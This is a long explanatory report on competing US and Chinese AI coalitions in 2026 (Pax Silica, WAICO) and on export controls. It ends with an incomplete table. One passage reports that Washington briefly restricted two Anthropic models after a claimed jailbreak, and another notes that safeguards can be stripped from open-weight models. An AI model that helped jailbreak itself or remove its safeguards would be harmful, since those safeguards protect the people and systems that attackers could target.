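# China's August 2026 answer to the US demand that countries choose sides on AI

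## What was said on 19 August 2026, and the background to it

On 19 August 2026 Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about American plans to make other countries choose between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI). The Paper, a Shanghai news site, had asked about a reported US letter to the governments behind the AI Opportunity Statement, an American text of June 2026. The letter would tell them that they could not also belong to initiatives that conflict with American ones. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (2026), Lin replied that all countries may decide for themselves whom they work with on AI and that China opposes forcing them to take sides. He also called for respect for "digital sovereignty", a state's claimed right to decide which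 digital technology, data rules and suppliers it uses.

The question involved two groupings of states. The US State Department began Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains with partner governments. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a China-led body in Shanghai whose founding agreement 29 governments signed in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Reuters had reported the draft letter on 14 August, when Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

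### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and applications. Each layer needs the ones beneath it, so a country that controls a lower layer can delay other countries' work on the layers above it.

At the bottom are the metals, including rare earths, that go into chips, magnets and electrical equipment. China has the advantage here, more through refining than mining, because ore from other countries often has to go through Chinese plants before anyone can use it. Reuters referred to Chinese "near-monopolies over critical minerals" in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. That helps explain why Washington gave so much attention to Kazakhstan, which has large reserves, when the country joined Pax Silica. But a new mine does little for buyers until someone outside China can also process its ore.

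Energy limits everyone who builds AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found that their power needs had doubled every year. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the leading system in March 2025. It had 200,000 AI chips and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

The US and its partners are strongest in chips, but the US cannot hold that lead alone because its partners matter just as much. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each company has at least 80% of the world market for its step, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July by 40 experts from all regions. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in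 June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

China also makes AI chips, mainly Huawei's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its collection of reports, *Geopolitics of AI*, adds that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

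How far China trails in data centres depends on what one counts, but all the estimates below put its share under a fifth. The UN panel found that the US had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Epoch AI used customs records to trace where the chips went, and estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the US share of what countries acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but those chips are weaker on average, partly because of export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of the world's computing power at an eighth, including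 what Chinese users rent over the internet.

The gap is wider among the largest sites. China had three of the world's 60 biggest AI data centres in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that one Huawei centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Closed and open-weight models

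Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access over the internet. It can watch for misuse, raise the price or cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. (Rebuilding it from scratch is another matter, since that would take the training data and much else that the developer may keep back.)

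With an open-weight model, a government worried about dependence can keep sensitive data in the country, and the producer cannot revoke access. The United Nations panel calls this a "sovereignty advantage". But users can also remove the safeguards against misuse, and the producer can neither see this happen nor intervene.

The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 are closed and American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April, Chan (2026) estimated that China's top models lagged by several months or more and gave limited computing power as a cause. That same month, researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead",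 as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The two judgements differ less than they seem to, because Stanford's covered research output and citations as well as model performance, and a model can be months behind and still score close to the leader.

Chinese models have also spread widely. Lazarus (2026) reported in August, in *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race*, that AI from China's Alibaba had become the most downloaded in the world. But Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

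A country that builds neither chips nor leading models may have good reason to buy from both sides, running a free Chinese model on American-designed chips. Diplomats call this hedging, which means keeping ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. Hedging has limits even without American pressure. In August, Reuters reported in the story published in The Jerusalem Post that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to some of China's leading models. Model weights already downloaded would keep working, but users abroad might never get newer versions.

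### Export controls on both sides

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. Nvidia could legally sell its A100 chip in China until October 2022, according to ChinaTalk. That month, the US Commerce Department introduced controls on advanced AI chips, which it tightened a year later. Nvidia developed the H20, a chip for China that complied with the rules, but in April 2025 the department required a licence for it too, according to Epoch AI.

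American policy loosened in December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, at the time its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. According to the American think tank IFP, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals. In mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the approvals had come and production for China would restart.

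Chips also get around the controls, partly through other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Washington would struggle to close such a route without the other government's help, which is a practical reason for wanting a coalition.

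China's leverage comes from minerals. In April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Foreign manufacturers now had to apply to the Chinese government for material they had previously just ordered, and a factory that lacks one such part may have to stop. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, described China's hold on minerals as a "retaliatory weapon" in the tariff war.

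Each government can therefore hurt the other, though China is more exposed in semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that a supply shock there would hit China 2.7 times as hard as the US. According to Reuters, Pax Silica aims to move partners toward joint projects and export controls, and to make them less reliant on adversaries for minerals, chips and models. If it works, China loses suppliers and some of its leverage over the countries that buy its minerals. Lin defended every country's right to choose its partners as a matter of principle, but China also has a material interest in which partners they choose.

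### Declarations and treaties

A government joins Pax Silica by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding statement of shared intentions. A signatory that acts against those intentions breaks no law, but the others may leave it out of meetings or joint investments. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text, is even looser. Its signatories have "symbolically agreed" on a common purpose with the US, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

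A treaty creates obligations under international law. A treaty that founds an organisation normally gives it separate legal status, governing bodies, voting rules and a budget, and sets out how members can leave. Signing is usually only the first step. Most states take on the obligations when they ratify the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and it takes effect once enough states have ratified it. The 29 signatures on the WAICO agreement therefore do not necessarily mean 29 members.

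A non-binding declaration cannot legally stop a signatory from joining a treaty organisation, so the American demand that countries not belong to both depends on Washington's power to exclude those that do. A government can also leave a declaration informally by no longer taking part, whereas leaving a treaty body generally takes formal notice.

### The ministry's press conference

Lin was speaking at the foreign ministry's regular press conference, held in Beijing on most working days. A spokesman takes questions from Chinese and foreign media, and the ministry posts a transcript. On 19 August the AI question came between one about Japanese members of parliament and one about Taiwan.

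An answer given there is the Chinese government's official, on-the-record position. It has no legal force, and it ranks below a formal statement in the ministry's name or a speech by the foreign minister or President Xi Jinping. Spokesmen can also avoid answering. Minutes before the AI question, a Japanese broadcaster had asked about an invitation from the Communist Party to those members of parliament, and Lin said he was "not aware of that" and referred the reporter to the competent authorities. The Paper's question about AI got a full paragraph in reply, which suggests that the ministry had a text ready.

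Its question followed the Reuters story closely, down to the remark by an unnamed US official. Questions from Chinese outlets sometimes give the spokesman an accusation to rebut, though the similarity does not show that anyone arranged this one. In the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), for example, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Lin about a claim, which it credited to The Economist, that China's open-source AI is a trap. Beijing evidently wanted foreigners to read the August answer. The state news agency Xinhua published its own English story, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), about an hour after the ministry's transcript.

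Little in the answer was new. On 5 June another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). "Bloc confrontation", the ministry's English for the division of states into opposed camps, is a stock phrase used well beyond technology. Lin had used it in March about a planned ammunition line in the Philippines, as the state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China* (2026). His August reply is good evidence of a settled Chinese line, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if the letter went out, since he announced no countermeasure.

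## How the United States built its coalition, December 2025 to July 2026

The coalition that prompted The Paper's question to Lin began at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration there, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed the initiative. He had sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and had long warned about security and economic risks from China, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

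At the launch, the State Department described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others" (IBTimes UK, *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*). The following week, Helberg said it would help members strengthen their own supply chains without penalising outsiders such as China (Kyiv Post, *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*).

American conduct at the time partly supports this. Trump made his decision on the H200 chip in the same week as the summit, an odd step for a government trying to cut China off. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* counted the decision against the coalition because it was inconsistent with the stakes that officials had described to their partners.

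Later American speeches are harder to reconcile with the launch statement. Opening the second summit in June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said Pax Silica was meant to keep critical technologies "in trusted hands", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). That implies keeping them from others. *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, describes the aim as a "political and material perimeter". Washington's best defence is that the perimeter covers only some technologies, and members can still trade with China in everything else.

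### Who signed, and when

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union (EU), Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
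| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Published counts of the signatories differ, even for the launch. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the UAE as signing that day, but according to eNewsTime's *AI Dominance Push*, both took part in the summit without joining the Declaration.

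In June, Helberg announced nine newcomers and a total of 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). His list did not include El Salvador, which Tanner and colleagues count among ten newcomers in their total of 24. The names come to 23 even without El Salvador, so Helberg probably did not count the United States. Leaving out the United States would also explain why Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes the EU and 23 other countries, including Italy, as joining the American initiative.

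Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan's separate statement, from January 2026, did not make it a signatory, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, though American officials have hinted that it may sign later. Without Taiwan, Bean's figure agrees with the 25 signatories that ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* gives for August. (One date remains in doubt. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* has Greece signing before the EU's decision to join, but this does not affect the total.)

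The coalition also has a wider reach in Europe than the number suggests. Six EU countries signed individually, and the European Commission signed for the whole EU. This connects France to Pax Silica, although France had been the loudest sceptic and had called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe.

The EU joined on its own conditions. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the European Commission assured member governments in a statement that the Declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU free to make its own rules. Some governments had feared that Washington might use the initiative to divide them, and the Commission promised to work with them to keep the EU united. It also said it would ask the US to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The Commission's 25 June notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica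 declaration* (2026), presented this kind of cooperation as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", an idea much like the one China's foreign ministry used against Washington two months later.

Other members had different reasons. Singapore leans towards China economically and towards the US on defence, and Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* describes signing as a way to stay on good terms with both without giving up much. The UAE wanted to influence the rules early, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. In February, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had proposed a system to continuously verify where American-designed chips were and who was using them. Such a system would address US concerns about smuggling and make it easier for the UAE to keep buying the chips.

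### What the Declaration's signatories undertake

The Declaration is about a page long and has no numbered articles. In the opening paragraphs, the signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. They recognise that they depend on reliable supply chains and that AI is reorganising the world economy. They then declare a "shared vision" of closer partnership through common efforts on infrastructure, incentives and investment security, which usually means screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies.

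The signatories also encourage cooperation on every layer of the AI stack, including minerals refining, energy, chips, data networks and the most advanced models. They want to draw on the money and inventiveness of private companies, and they support a "shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors".

The main benefit for members is access to AI technology. In a paragraph about dependence, the signatories say they believe that economic security requires reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They add that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest thing to a promise in the text, but it is weak, because "endeavor" doesn't oblige anyone to deliver a particular chip or model and the text doesn't define a trusted partner.

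The clauses on competition and security most obviously concern China, though it is never named. The signatories consider coordination essential to protect investors from overcapacity (more factories than the market needs) and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices). They see a need to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, wording that leaves each government with its own policies. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices and to cooperate on investment security. They seek to build trusted information networks, including data centres, undersea cables and other fibre-optic cables.

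The Declaration does not forbid signatories to join other organisations. It has no membership test, budget or expulsion procedure. Washington could argue that a government that joins a Chinese-led AI body puts at risk the sensitive technology it agreed to help protect. That argument would have some weight if the body gave its members access to one another's chips or models. It would justify caution about what to share with that government, but the Declaration would still provide no basis for a ban on membership.

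A harsher wording was in circulation in December. NE Global printed what it called the complete Declaration, and its text differs from the one that Australia published:

| Subject | Text in NE Global | Text published by Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Whom to protect technology from | "countries or entities of concern" | nobody named |
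| Non-market practices | those "of third countries" | no countries mentioned |
| Networks to build | "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |

The NE Global text also begins with a tribute to President Trump's economic diplomacy that the Australian text lacks. The NE Global version may be an American draft from before the signing, and its garbled phrase "countries with countries or entities of concern" looks like unfinished editing. According to eNewsTime, the text that South Korea's foreign ministry released also has "excessive dependencies", so two signatories published the milder version of that clause.

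If so, the signed text dropped the words that pointed most clearly at China. The most important change was the removal of "only". With that word, signatories would have sought to keep untrusted equipment, in practice probably Huawei's, out of their cables and data centres altogether. Even that clause was about equipment, and neither version mentions membership of other organisations.

Several governments were careful to describe the text as a light commitment. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025) called it "non-binding" two days after the summit, and its permanent secretary spoke of using AI for the public good.

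### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, the US offered governments a second, shorter text. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it in full as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. After a preamble about trusted collaboration and fair competition, the text lists three priorities.

The signatories say they "support the adoption of policies" that advance innovation and investment, and "aim to champion" a pro-growth regulatory environment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a preference for growth over strict rules on AI. The statement does not identify any rule that a signatory should repeal or avoid.

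The priority on cooperation covers joint research on energy infrastructure, critical minerals and chips. It also contains the most ambitious line in the text, a plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. The United States leads in chip design and models, but the word "our" suggests that other signatories could supply parts of the package. A Japanese machine maker or an Emirati data centre operator might gain from that. In practice, a country with neither kind of company is being offered the chance to buy the package.

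On private industry, the signatories seek more cross-border venture capital, new data centres and wider access to computing power. They also want innovation in trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models". A government can run a Chinese open-weight model without violating this passage, though American officials could later decide that such a model is not trusted.

The statement mentions neither China nor Pax Silica, and it has no exclusivity clause. Governments that signed it had reason to think they were endorsing only a general approach to AI policy. This matters for the draft letter of August, which was addressed to those governments.

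Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 35 "countries and regions" as signatories of the AI statement, and the State Department published their names on 26 June. The US, Japan, Qatar and the UAE had also signed the Declaration. Bahrain signed the AI statement but not the Declaration. Estonia did the same and became an observer in Pax Silica, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). The Declaration had only 25 signatories by August, so at least ten of the 35 had not signed it.

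People confused the two texts from the start. Estonia's ministry called the AI statement the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence". Middle East AI News wrote that Pax Silica had grown to 35 members, but reported in the same article that Bahrain had not been admitted. The difference between attending, observing, endorsing and joining may have seemed unimportant to a small foreign ministry in June, but it began to matter once Washington considered attaching a condition.

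### Projects and money announced in June

The second summit took place on 25 and 26 June at the US Institute of Peace in Washington, where officials from at least two dozen countries met technology companies and investors. Landau argued that no country controls every part of the AI supply chain and that the partners' combined abilities exceed those of any centrally planned economy. This is the strongest argument for the coalition, and the division of labour among Nvidia, TSMC and ASML supports it.

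The most concrete project was Pax Pass, a system for moving chips, AI equipment and critical minerals through ports faster. It checks a cargo's origin, uses AI to assess its risk, and speeds up customs clearance for shipments that pass. The US committed $50 million in foreign aid to it. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department invited bids on 1 July for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money comes from an international fund that Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

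Pax Pass starts as a pilot with Panama's port and customs authorities. If that works, the State Department plans to extend it to other countries. Bean notes that the candidates include India and also Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. The system would have a second use, since live data on where chips and minerals are could help officials catch smugglers. A shipping company may see it as a way to shorten queues, while Washington also gets a view of cargo passing through other countries' ports. (Bean gives the funding request as $50 billion, almost certainly a slip for $50 million.)

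Helberg also announced the Foundry School, a programme with Stanford University to train engineers, entrepreneurs and manufacturing managers, and a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. A larger investment plan, a Pax Silica fund bringing together Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, was still a proposal. Bean also describes plans for an AI industrial park in the Philippines, for which the partners had not yet agreed terms with private companies.

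These results were modest for a project meant to reorganise the supply of AI. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. Some also thought its funding was too small for its aims, though more CHIPS Act money seemed likely to follow.

According to Bean, critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused, centred on the US and inconsistent in its choice of members. Neither Canada, which attended the first summit as a guest, nor Mexico is a member, although both border the US and have close economic ties to it. ORF America called the first group of partners "haphazard" in December, when India, Taiwan and the EU were also not members.

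Bean accepts part of this criticism but still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group for the purpose. The US makes separate agreements with each partner, so it can ask each for what that country does well, such as minerals from one and chip packaging or port services from another. The loose form also let the group grow easily from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, which addressed much of the early complaint about membership. But it also lets a government join without changing anything it does. Bean advised announcing firm investments, mineral purchases or building work by the first anniversary in December 2026.

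### The export programme and the charge of copying

Pax Silica works alongside the American AI exports programme, a separate effort to sell AI abroad that Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The programme combines infrastructure, software tools and models into packages that foreign buyers can use quickly, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Companies the government selects get faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit, and help from American diplomats in winning contracts. Applications closed on 30 June 2026, four days after the summit ended.

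In theory, the two efforts complemented each other. Pax Silica would secure the minerals, chips and factories, and the programme would sell what was made with them. American officials also had an answer for governments worried about dependence. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". On this view, a country that buys an American data centre gains independence because it can run AI at home instead of renting it from abroad.

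In April 2026 American officials accused Chinese firms, in a White House memo and a diplomatic cable, of copying US models. If the charge is right, American companies paid for part of the work behind China's cheap models. That is a serious objection to the view that countries should buy whatever is best value. But it may not persuade a buyer with a small budget, who gets a free model either way and doesn't share the American companies' losses. To win over that buyer, Washington had to offer something better and show that it would remain available.

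### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, thirteen days before the summit, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on two of the most advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the US, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for all customers, including Americans.

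The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Mythos was known for its ability to find software weaknesses, which both attackers and defenders can use. The official added that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold back the new models.

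Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only one narrow technique, which concerned Fable 5 and uncovered "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said that other models on the market could find the same flaws, so the standard behind the order would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process.

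The order also affected US allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards but was not exempt. The EU received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

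The restriction was still in force when the Pax Silica summit opened, so ministers heard about trusted partners and shared technology while no foreign citizen could legally use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. On 26 June, the summit's second day, the administration let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactive work on security problems, according to DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners.

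Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the restriction undercut the whole export strategy. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance of the internet. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European governments and customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and their distrust outlasted the US reforms. In Kerry's view, the restriction on Anthropic repeated the mistake because it "brands allies as adversaries" and gives them reason to respond in kind. Kerry also cites 46 countries that were already putting public money into about 135 projects to develop their own AI.

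The comparison with Snowden is limited because he exposed a lasting, secret programme, whereas this restriction was public and ended after 18 days. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted by Axios, said it could prove "a one-off" and that the export programme still had much to offer companies. The White House defended the order as part of balancing innovation against national security. A government that believes a model could help attackers break into critical systems has a duty to act, and if it acts early, it may have to rely on incomplete evidence.

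For foreign buyers, though, the length of the interruption matters less than Washington's power to repeat it. The US government had shown that it could switch off a leading American model abroad with a letter sent on a Friday afternoon. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government". The episode also strengthened the case for Chinese open-weight models.

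In the article, Kerry urged the administration to follow through on Pax Silica and to include trusted partners in safety reviews of the most advanced models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many of the signatories were asking for reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

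## How China built its own organisation, July 2025 to July 2026

While Washington's partners were asking whether they would keep their access to American models, China was preparing WAICO, an organisation for countries that mostly build neither chips nor leading models. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual trade show and policy meeting in Shanghai. The proposal came more than four months before the first Pax Silica summit, so WAICO did not begin as an answer to the American coalition.

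The proposal was vague at first. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the new body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the conference, China also issued a 13-point action plan on global AI governance. The plan called on countries to cooperate on data centres and networks, open-source software and technical standards, to help developing countries acquire AI skills, and to work mainly through the United Nations. Most of these ideas reappeared a year later in WAICO's programme.

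President Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. The US skipped the leaders' part of the summit, and according to Tanner and colleagues, Xi used its absence to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI. Of the other 20 APEC members, only Indonesia, Malaysia and Russia signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, though Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

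On 17 June 2026, eight days before the second Pax Silica summit, the Chinese government's press office presented a white paper on global governance. The same day, state media reported that China was speeding up preparations for WAICO, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The official justification was that the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, had called for help in closing the digital technology gap (CGTN, 2026).

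The consultations before the first session of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance provide independent evidence of that demand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN invited all 193 member states to the session, which it held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Nine days after the session ended, China had an organisation to offer that promised capacity-building above all.

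### The signing and Xi's speech

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended.

On the same day, Lin Jian told reporters that China "opposes drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades" in AI, as quoted in Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). Lin named no country, but the remark fits American chip controls best. It came a month before the answer about the draft letter and contains much of the same argument. Lin qualified it by adding that China wanted to coordinate development with security, the reason governments usually give for restricting their own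 technology exports.

Xi opened the conference the next day. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Li had given the main speech the year before, so Xi's appearance showed that China's top leader backed the project. Xi called WAICO a major Chinese response to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He made four proposals in the speech and said that countries should make AI a source of shared prosperity and security and build a fair system for governing it together, according to a summary published alongside Yicai's *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转* (2026). Reuters headlined its report "Xi pitches China as leader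 of new global AI order".

Guterres supplied the endorsement that Beijing probably valued most. The secretary-general called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. AI, Guterres said, "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This is a good argument for a body with many members, but China belongs to the handful too. (Both quotations come from Xinhua, which had every reason to select the friendliest lines.)

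### What the founding agreement provides

The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", in the Chinese foreign ministry's translation. The agreement cites the purposes of the UN Charter, which include friendly relations based on the equal rights of peoples.

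WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The Council can create working groups and subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. A government worried about Washington's reaction could therefore attend as an observer without becoming a member.

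SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation:

- **Capacity-building:** policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, with the aim that developing countries benefit equally from AI.
- **Matching supply and demand:** bringing together countries that want to use AI and those that can provide it, along with industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects.
- **Support for the United Nations:** help in carrying out the UN's development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among member states on digital technology.

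Neither SESEC nor the ministry explains how the Council votes, who pays for the Secretariat, what members must contribute, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. These provisions determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the others can outvote Beijing. If the Council works by consensus, China can block any decision, but so can a small member such as Lesotho. Funding could matter more than votes, because China's economy is larger than those of all the other signatories combined. China would pay more than half of any budget based on economic size, and a Secretariat in Shanghai funded mostly by China would find it hard to defy the Chinese government.

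Chinese officials call the signatories "founding members", but in July none had finished joining. In November the foreign ministry announced that China was the first to approve the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

Neither SESEC nor the ministry mentions any limit on members joining other groupings. China's conduct suggests that there isn't one, or at least that Beijing does not mean to enforce it. It welcomed Kazakhstan's signature three weeks after Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. China's organisation also offers observer seats to every state, which an exclusive club would have little reason to do. Overlapping membership carried little risk for China, since it was the one recruiting from the other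 side. But the Pax Silica Declaration has no exclusivity clause either, so the idea of a forced choice that appeared in August was new to both groupings.

### Who signed

Eight more countries signed within about three weeks of the ceremony. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed together on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses SESEC's list, which counts Russia and Kazakhstan as Asian.

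| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed by 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
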